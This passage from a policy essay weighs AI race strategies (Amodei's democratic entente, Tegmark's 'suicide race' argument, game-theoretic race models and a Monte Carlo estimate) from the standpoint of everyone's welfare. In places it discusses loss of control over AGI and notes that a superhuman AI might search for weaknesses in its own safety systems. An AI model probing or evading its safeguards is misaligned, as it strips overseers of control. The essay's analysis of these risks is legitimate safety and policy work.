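The condition is also likely to exclude many of the people who need help most. A dictator may lose little when his subjects die of malaria and may fear the coalition's political terms much more, and his subjects cannot vote him out for refusing them. Some non-aligned democracies would face a milder version of this problem, because they may have good reasons not to join an American bloc, such as a border with China.

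Amodei could reply that unconditional generosity has a poor record of spreading freedom. He points out that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, and that it did not. If AI is a powerful tool of repression, giving it to a dictator without conditions could make his rule permanent, while withholding it gives his government a reason to reform. But trade also helped hundreds of millions of Chinese people out of poverty, so by the standard of welfare the policy did a great deal of good.

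An invented example shows how effective the leverage would have to be. Suppose a package of medicines would be worth 100 to a country's people, but only 80 of that would reach them under their present ruler, while reform would deliver the full 100 and add freedoms worth another 100. Withholding the package until the ruler reforms is then better for those people than giving it unconditionally only if the chance of reform is more than 40%. If he merely changes diplomatic sides and governs as before, they get the same 80 they would have got from a gift, and may get it later. The coalition would benefit, as would people elsewhere if its lead really made the world safer. Amodei's wording, support for a strategy to promote democracy, could cover either reform or a change of sides.

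Another reply is that technology spreads regardless of what governments intend. Amodei gives the example of mobile phones, which spread across sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without charity. Software is even cheaper to distribute. But HIV drugs spread much more slowly through markets. Effective combination treatment reached rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed it still did not have it. Cheap generic drugs and large aid programmes eventually closed much of the gap, but millions died in the meantime. Companies can also sell only what governments allow, and the entente strategy starts by restricting chip sales.

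The case for attaching conditions is strongest for advanced chips and the most capable general models, which a government could use against its own people or its neighbours. It is weakest for vaccines and crop varieties, which are hard to misuse. A coalition could attach conditions to the chips and models and give the vaccines and crop varieties to everyone. It would keep most of its leverage, and far fewer people would die than if it attached conditions to everything. Amodei does not rule this out in his essay, but he does not promise it either.

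### Atoms for Peace as a precedent

Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. Amodei mentions the programme in passing and does not examine how it turned out.

Recipients did gain from Eisenhower's proposal. Dozens of countries acquired research reactors, trained physicists and engineers, and made isotopes for cancer treatment, medical scans and plant breeding. The proposal also led to the founding in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. But Eisenhower had also spoken of abundant electricity for regions that lacked it, and this never came to most poor countries because reactors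 were too expensive for them. More than seventy years after the speech, the only nuclear power station operating in Africa is in South Africa.

India is the best-known example of what went wrong. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for international inspectors. Indian engineers extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. India called the explosion peaceful. Pakistan, which already had a weapons programme, pressed on with it, and both countries tested weapons in 1998. More than a billion and a half people in South Asia now live with the risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

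The American programme was only partly to blame. The reactor was Canadian, and India had excellent physicists who might have built a bomb without foreign help, though probably later. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, partly because of the inspections that grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. Political scientists still disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely.

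India's experience also shows that such a promise can be broken. American companies built India's first nuclear power station, which opened at Tarapur in 1969, and the United States agreed to supply its fuel for thirty years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law that required recipients to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, American deliveries became unreliable and then ended, and France took over the supply in 1982. Congress had a good reason to tighten the rules, but the people who depended on Tarapur's electricity had done nothing to deserve to lose the American fuel.

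Eisenhower's programme was in one respect more generous than the entente would be, because it helped India even though India was a leader of the non-aligned countries. Washington did this partly because it worried that Moscow would offer help instead. India could later replace American fuel with French fuel because there was more than one supplier. If the entente succeeded completely, poor countries would have only one supplier of advanced AI.

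Preventing misuse conflicts more directly with making a firm promise to share benefits when the technology is AI rather than nuclear power. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and a system that designs vaccines may also help someone design a virus. The coalition would therefore be safer sharing finished medicines, or access to models that run in its own data centres. But it could switch off that access within hours, whereas India kept its reactors when relations broke down.

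### The 2026 restatement

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, returns to the subject and covers the risks at much greater length. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei fears that AI could let dictators rule without relying on people who might refuse orders. Besides robot armies and total surveillance, he warns of propaganda that adapts to each person over years and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

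Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state that already represses the Uyghurs. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does. This matters to an impartialist because it makes the welfare of Chinese people a reason to worry about a Chinese lead.

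Amodei's essay does not show that an American lead would protect people in China. His main proposal is to stop selling China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, which he thinks could slow China by a few years at most. The Chinese government already watches its citizens with AI, and Amodei says an AI-enabled dictatorship may be the default outcome there. The government would not need the world's best model to build one. The chip shortage would also hold back Chinese hospitals and laboratories. That harm to people in China is fairly certain and immediate, while any benefit to them depends on what the coalition does with its lead.

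Amodei suggests that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and that democratic intelligence services could disrupt them from the inside. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He considers the stronger view that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. If that view became policy, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the coalition meant to remove them, and they would have more reason to race.

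Amodei's argument against a balance of power deserves more attention from critics than it usually gets. He argues that if several powers had strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people indefinitely, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A stable balance might prevent war without helping the people trapped in the worst states, so it is not enough for someone who cares about everyone's welfare.

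Amodei also presents the lead as a safety margin, an idea he developed further in his later essays on pacing. The margin would help people everywhere if the leader used it to proceed more cautiously.

The offer to share AI's benefits with other countries has become much less prominent. It is not among the five defences Amodei lists against the seizure of power with AI, which are withholding chips from China, arming democracies, limiting what democracies do at home, creating an international taboo, and watching AI companies closely. He praises aid programmes that have saved tens of millions of lives in poor countries, but his main remedy for extreme inequality is progressive taxation. National governments mostly spend such taxes on their own citizens, so an American tax on AI companies could make every American comfortable without sending anything to poor countries such as Malawi.

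### Limits for democracies, and whom they protect

The most original part of the essay is the limits it sets on how democracies use AI. Amodei says they should use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate. He asks for great caution with autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, rather than a ban, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

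The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* says Amodei considers the same tools legitimate when democracies use them against autocracies abroad. That overstates his position somewhat. He wants a taboo on large-scale surveillance and propaganda in general, and in 2024 he thought democracies would probably need only to counter hostile propaganda, not spread their own. But his absolute limits apply only domestically. An American ban on domestic surveillance would cover about 4% of humanity, while Brazilians and Kenyans, for example, would have to rely on a taboo that does not yet exist.

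### The Current Affairs critique

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, attacks the division between democracies and autocracies that Amodei's whole strategy depends on, and calls his view of the world childlike. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, whereas other countries need to know whether that government is aggressive. By that test it considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president, and Donald Trump's threats to take Greenland by force.

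The magazine also says the word "entente" recalls 1914, when a local crisis drew all the members of Europe's two armed alliances into the First World War. It criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, others see a threat and arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. It recommends working with China and through the United Nations.

Some of this is unfair to Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks democracies with strong AI as the second most serious threat, ahead of less democratic countries with large data centres, and says that some of democracies' safeguards are already eroding, so he does not simply divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He also lists AI companies as a threat, which by implication includes his own. He says that a problem as large as inequality will ultimately require government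 intervention, although the magazine suggests he would leave it to the generosity of the rich.

The magazine's distinction between repression and aggression is also hard to reconcile with its own concern for humanity. It asks why the United States should fear a China that only oppresses its own people, which a strict nationalist might also ask. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the harm a government does to its own people matters as much as the harm it does to foreigners, and it can be just as large. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people without any foreign war.

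But the critique is right that Amodei overlooks what democracies might do to people in other countries. When he discusses the danger from democracies, he worries that they will turn AI against their own citizens, although their record abroad gives more cause for concern. A government can respect its voters' rights and still bomb another country. Most people affected by an American lead would be foreigners, so how the United States treats foreigners is better evidence about their future than how it treats Americans. The past is an imperfect guide for both the United States and China, since China has never been as powerful as the United States and weakness may have restrained it.

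The magazine is mostly right about the security dilemma. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that countries might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, and that this could be destabilising. He does not discuss how China would react to a coalition that sought military superiority over it. He dismisses a halt on the grounds that no one could enforce it, so autocracies would continue. The magazine does not answer this argument. It calls for cooperation and stronger international law but does not explain how either side would check that the other was complying.

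### The dispute with the Pentagon

A few weeks after Amodei wrote about limits for democracies, a dispute between his company, Anthropic, and the US military tested those limits. Anthropic's models already ran on the government's classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using them for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), ordered his officials in January to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to label the company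 a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

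The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. In a democracy, elected officials control the armed forces, and a private company's terms of service have no such authority. Anthropic itself says that operational decisions belong to the military. A general may also reasonably worry about software that could refuse a task during a battle. These are grounds for the government to buy its AI from someone else, but much weaker grounds for punishing a supplier that stated its terms openly.

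The courts have split on that question. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the government's wider campaign against Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation. The military could still stop using Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, but it could not tell its contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations.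 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

The result is discouraging for Amodei's strategy but leaves some hope. He had written that the entente would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and extraordinarily wise decisions. Sixteen months later, the coalition's leading government was trying to exclude one of its leading AI companies for insisting on two limits. The executive branch did not accept even a restriction meant to protect the country's own citizens. But the company publicly refused the military, sued it and won one of two cases. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. Such checks are part of what Amodei wants to preserve, but they depend on courts that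 take months to rule, and a fast AI transition might not allow that much time.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

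Foreigners have less at stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than the publicity might suggest. The limit on autonomous weapons would protect them, since such weapons would mostly target foreigners, but the limit on surveillance would not. In his statement, Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, generally does not cover foreigners abroad. Even if Anthropic won completely, its contracts would not stop the Pentagon from using AI to sort through the private messages of people in Lagos.

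## Tegmark's objection that the race has no winner

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that someone can win the race and then decide how to use the lead. Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, disputed this in October 2024, the month Amodei published his plan. *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that people will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else.

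### Arms race or suicide race

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. By 2024 many leading researchers and company heads expected AGI within 5 to 15 years, but work on controlling it had gone much more slowly. Engineers might keep a system smarter than humans in check with mathematical proofs or similar methods, or give it goals that match human interests and still do so after many rounds of self-improvement. Tegmark thought it very unlikely that either approach would be ready in time. Most of what companies called alignment only trained models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to voice Nazi views.

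Tegmark thinks that if the West follows Amodei's advice to scale up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to get ahead.

Tegmark's argument is meant to persuade even American nationalists, since an uncontrolled AGI would overthrow the US government along with every other human centre of power. An impartialist can accept this and add that nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. Those two countries at least choose whether to gamble, and one of them stands to gain if it succeeds. Everyone else, like the girl in Azerbaijan, bears the risk without making that choice. Tegmark also says that all of humanity should have a say in its destiny, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

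The weak point is Tegmark's claim about control, which he supports mostly by pointing out that nobody has a convincing plan. When he challenged readers to produce one, some pointed to published sketches, and one proposed training models on large artificial datasets that show human values, before the models can fool their evaluators. Tegmark replied that this plan offered no theorems and no numerical limit on the risk. The reader who proposed it thought several layers of imperfect safeguards could be enough. Engineers run many dangerous machines that way, but a superhuman AI, unlike an aircraft, might search for weaknesses in its own safety systems.

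### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. He thinks such tools could improve medicine, cut road deaths and help poor countries develop. Each government would set safety standards, as governments already do for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their products met them. The standards would be numerical, like those Tegmark cites for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose chance of a meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year. AGI could not be sold until its makers could offer a guarantee of that kind, and the rules would also cover its development.

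He expects both the United States and China to adopt such standards without needing a treaty first, because neither government wants one of its own companies to overthrow it. The two countries could then harmonise their rules and press the rest of the world to follow.

Readers objected that Tegmark's definition of "tool" AI assumes a degree of control that engineers have yet to achieve. Most people would take a "tool" to be something that does nothing on its own, but his definition would also cover an independent agent as long as someone could control it, so "build only tool AI" comes close to meaning "build AI safely". Another reader pointed out that a harmless assistant could help its user write a dangerous system. Tegmark accepted that reasonable standards would have to ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. Regulators would find that line much harder to draw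 in 2026 than in 2024, since the leading models now work as agents and do a growing share of AI research.

Tegmark's plan would greatly reduce the risk to people outside the two powers. He says it would also make the whole world vastly richer, but it includes no commitment to share the tools. Washington and Beijing would be "strong-arming" other countries into compliance, so those countries would again live under rules they did not make. Protecting everyone's safety is a better reason to pressure countries than seeking supremacy, but governments asked to give up AGI could reasonably ask for something in return.

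Waiting has a downside too. Tegmark says safe AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during that time, and AGI might have saved some of them. He answers that tools could provide nearly all of AGI's benefits. If he is wrong, the delay would do far more harm, especially to people who are already old or ill.

### Two states and three levels of risk

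An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of catastrophe. Each of two states values winning at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a rival's victory with the AI under control at 1, and catastrophe at 0. Ranking defeat above catastrophe seems right. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

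A state that races alone wins unless catastrophe strikes. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so surviving the race is worth an average of 2.5 to each. The column headings give the risk of catastrophe, first if one state races and then if both do.

| What a state gets | 10% and 30% | 40% and 60% | 80% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
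| It holds back, rival races | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Both race | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 | 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.75 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, roughly the world Aschenbrenner describes when he says no treaty would hold. At risks of 40% and 60%, each state prefers to hold back if it is more than 40% confident that the other will, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. At the highest risks, holding back is best even against a rival that races. Tegmark's claim that each country would stop out of pure self-interest requires something like this last case.

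A state in the example will break a truce if the risk of catastrophe from racing alone is below 25%, because a 75% chance of 4 is worth 3, the same as keeping the truce. That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion with a similar model. In that model, someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should keep a truce if the risk is above 10%. Fear of losing can justify racing against a rival that is already racing, but a state's only reason to race against one that is holding back is the appeal of winning.

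The attraction may also be smaller than it looks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. If victory were worth 3.2 instead of 4, racing alone at a 10% risk would bring only 2.88, and a state would keep the truce even in the first column.

Holding back while a rival races is harder to justify than the word "suicide" suggests. In the example, it is best only if joining the race would cut the chance of survival by more than 60%. If the risk is 80% with one racer and 95% with two, joining cuts that chance from 20% to 5%, a fall of three-quarters. But if the risk were 80% in both cases, joining would add no danger, and it would be worth 0.5 while holding back would be worth only 0.2. Unilateral restraint therefore makes sense mainly when it lowers the total risk or persuades the rival to slow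 down.

### The payoff to everyone else

Suppose there is also a third country that isn't racing. Its people value mutual restraint at 3, a controlled victory by either state at 2 (because the winner shares some of the gains), and catastrophe at 0.

| What the third country gets | 10% and 30% | 40% and 60% | 80% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One state races | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
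| Both race | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the first column, a state that breaks the truce gains 0.6, while its rival loses 2.1 and the third country loses 1.2. If these numbers measured welfare per person and the United States broke the truce, the rest of humanity would lose about fifty times as much in total as Americans gained. If anything, the numbers make racing look better than it is, because a government probably values winning more than its citizens would benefit from it.

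The sharing that advocates of a lead promise could reverse this. If a controlled victory were worth more than about 3.3 to the third country, its people would be better off with a single racer at a 10% risk than with mutual restraint. With two racers at a 30% risk, the victory would have to be worth about 4.3. A firm promise to share can therefore make some risk worthwhile for outsiders, but the winner has to give them more as the race gets riskier.

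Mutual restraint may also be impossible. If China were going to race regardless, people in third countries should want America to join only if an American victory would be enough better for them than a Chinese one to outweigh the extra danger. With risks of 10% and 30%, an American victory would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much to them. With 40% and 60% it would have to be worth twice as much, and with 80% and 95% seven times as much. An impartialist who thinks Chinese dominance would be far worse could accept the first ratio, and perhaps the second.

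### Why rivals cut corners

The example takes the risk as given, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the risk comes from the competitors' own choices. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level that team chose. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a team therefore regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

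The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each has less to lose by taking risks. With two teams that know nothing, a team that lowers its safety from 100% to 99% gains half a percentage point in its chance of winning. It also loses half a point through disasters in races it would have won anyway, so it has no reason to cut safety. With five teams the gain is the same, but each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the loss falls to a fifth of a point. Each team then benefits from cutting safety until it is down to 40%.

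Information adds danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Extra teams also add danger, with one exception. They can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by taking risks, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the 60% in the table would fall to 20%. A team that didn't care who succeeded would have no reason to cut safety. So in this model the danger comes from each team preferring its own victory. An impartialist would prefer their own team's victory only if it would be better for the world.

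But Armstrong and his co-authors left out the possibility of stopping. In their model, someone always builds the AI, the teams choose only once, and only the teams' welfare counts.

### What the newer models change

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating is larger than the shared harm from a dangerous AGI. When the harm is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Restraint is also easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits in the years before AGI arrives. The model has no equivalent of Tegmark's case, in which a country would hold back on its own, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the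 full harm.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a race that has already begun. A catastrophe would hit both players equally, whoever caused it, so even the prospect of a larger one would not deter either from going first. Similarly, a state in the example should still join when the risk is 80% whether or not it joins. The result depends on the assumption that waiting leaves the risk unchanged and that the loser gets almost nothing. Tan's remedies include making the winner share the prize, which weakens the motive to be first. Binding commitments to share could therefore make the race less dangerous, as well as helping people in other countries afterwards.

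*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how information about a rival can sometimes help end a race. In its model, each of two firms can see when the other stops. Once the risk is high enough, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and do the same. If that information arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring may not help at first, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The firms in the model can never restart, so stopping is more reassuring than a real pause would be.

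In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume while safety research catches up. They find three regions much like the columns in the example. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and when it is high, the firms no longer race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. They also note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about any of the losses to society. They model companies, but they think the results may apply to the United States and China.

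In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing laboratories with the same three under a common limit on research. Under the limit, they take 69 months rather than 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%.

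Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't estimates of what will happen. The result still shows how much of the danger might come from competition if the danger is that great. Gan's common limit also serves only the laboratories' joint interests. Counting everyone else's possible losses would favour going even slower, though the gains to customers and patients from better AI would favour going faster.

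### Whether a clear lead makes the leader careful

Defenders of a lead can find support in these models. When every team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows how capable the others are, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. At an enmity of 1, a lead of a quarter of a point allows a safety level of 25%, and a full point allows complete safety. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's argument for a safety margin.

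Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something similar on 338 people. Pairs of participants chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, and those who were behind more often. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one.

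The experiment only modestly supports the argument for a lead. Its participants risked only their own winnings. Winners also tended to have made more unsafe moves than losers, presumably because unsafe moves were faster. A country might therefore have to be reckless to gain a lead, even if it became careful afterward.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues suggest that a lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause and the country behind less willing. In their winner-takes-all case, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, two evenly matched rivals will each keep a mutual pause if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one has a lead slightly larger than the advantage a racer gets from neglecting safety, it will always keep the mutual pause. It will pause even while the other races if it thinks a catastrophe would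 be at least 1.4 times as bad as victory would be good. But the country behind will keep the mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad. Two of the researchers are at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but the result supports his opponents as much as it supports him.

A clear lead probably makes the leader more careful, if the leader knows it is ahead and cares about the danger. It makes the world safer only if the lead is too large for the other side to close by taking risks. American companies are also racing one another, so a lead over China gives an American laboratory little safety if another American laboratory is only a few weeks behind it.

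### Dictatorship or loss of control

One reader of Tegmark's essay replied that people who favour the entente may think lasting authoritarian rule is much more likely than the loss of control he worries about. For them, racing is a way to stop a dictator from building advanced AI first.

A second reader noted that the two dangers are connected, because humans can rule permanently through AI only if they keep control of it. Suppose the chance of lasting authoritarian rule is 60% if humans keep control. If they have a 90% chance of keeping control, the overall chance of such rule is 54% and the chance of losing control is 10%. If they have only a 20% chance of keeping it, the figures are 12% and 80%. Two people who agree about the risk of dictatorship can therefore still disagree about the race if they differ on how likely a state in a hurry is to keep control of what it builds. Whether Tegmark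 is right depends mostly on that probability.

Tegmark replied that even someone much more afraid of dictatorship should not want to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. Both powers could keep developing stronger tools, and mutual nuclear deterrence would keep them from conquering each other. This does not answer Amodei's objection that a balance of power does nothing for people already living under a dictatorship. National safety standards would keep a surveillance system under its owner's control, but would not protect the citizens it monitors.

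As of late 2026, the evidence doesn't settle how likely a hurried developer is to keep control. Tegmark's expectations about speed have held up well. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. They also report extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate the leading systems, and describe current assessments of what AI can do as imprecise and often wrong. These problems make it hard to give the numerical guarantee Tegmark wants. They show that safety methods are unreliable, but not that a superhuman system would escape.

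Many of the people closest to the technology act as if safety research is lagging behind AI progress. When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower progress so that safety research could catch up, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. These positions fit the middle column, where each side would stop if it could trust the other, but they don't support Tegmark's stronger claim that each side would stop even if the other didn't.

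Published estimates fall on both sides of the example's 25% threshold. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, the median forecast for human extinction was around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of any kind of catastrophe at 15% if a state races. At 15%, a state in the example would still break a truce, because it would get 3.4 by racing alone. The third country would get 1.7, a little over half of what it would get if both states held back.

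## A numerical estimate that favoured racing

Those payoffs were all invented, and small changes to them could change the outcome from a race to a truce. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) tried to use estimates instead. niplav compared how humanity would fare if the United States raced China to build AI powerful enough to transform the world and if it let China go first. niplav expected racing to come out worse and was surprised when it came out slightly better.

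The post scores each future by its value for humanity as a whole, with no bonus for an American victory. An impartialist can therefore use the estimate as it stands, or substitute different numbers and see how the result changes.

### The inputs and the result

niplav assigns a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future in which a multinational project builds the AI without time pressure. The 1 only sets the scale, and niplav does not claim that such a future would be good or even acceptable. The other inputs are guesses, and the first two numerical columns below give their averages. The last column multiplies the value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

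| Who builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Value after risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China, with no American rival | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| Multinational project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The estimated gap between American and Chinese leadership is small partly because the author expects nearly every government to use the far future poorly.

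A Monte Carlo analysis draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input and averages the results. In this one, racing scored 0.754 and ceding the race to China scored 0.722. niplav also tried a third policy, in which the United States stays out of the race and tries to persuade China to join the multinational project. If the attempt fails, China builds alone. This policy scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. (The post's first printout labels the racing figures as those for not racing, but a later one has them right.)

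The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand because the simulation draws risks and values independently, so only their averages affect the average result. The calculations in the rest of this discussion start from the post's inputs but do not appear in the post.

Compared with ceding, racing improves the outcome by 0.133 if the United States wins and worsens it by 0.082 if China wins, because China is more dangerous when it hurries. Racing is therefore better than ceding if the United States wins more than about 38% of the time. A score of 0.754 implies that the United States won about 53% of the simulated races.

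The post's summary says that seeking a multinational project is better than racing if the chance of success is at least 20%. But 20% was simply the second number the author tried. The policies break even where

0.722 + a(0.980 − 0.722) = 0.754

and that gives a chance of agreement, *a*, of 12 to 13%.

One reader objected that so many arbitrary inputs amounted to false precision, and that the author might as well just rank the outcomes. The author replied that people can't use a ranking to choose an action unless they also know how likely each outcome is. That seems right, and writing the inputs down also lets other people find the ones that most affect the result.

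### A one-year lead that almost disappears

A 53% chance of winning is very low for a country that niplav puts a year ahead. The figure is so low because the simulation draws the two countries' dates separately. The United States' date comes from a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 2035 with 70% of the weight and a much wider one centred on 2060 with 30%. China's curves sit one year later. In 42% of races, one country's date comes from the early curve and the other's from the late one, so random differences of decades can outweigh the one-year lead. But most of the uncertainty is about how hard the technology is to build, which should be much the same in both countries.

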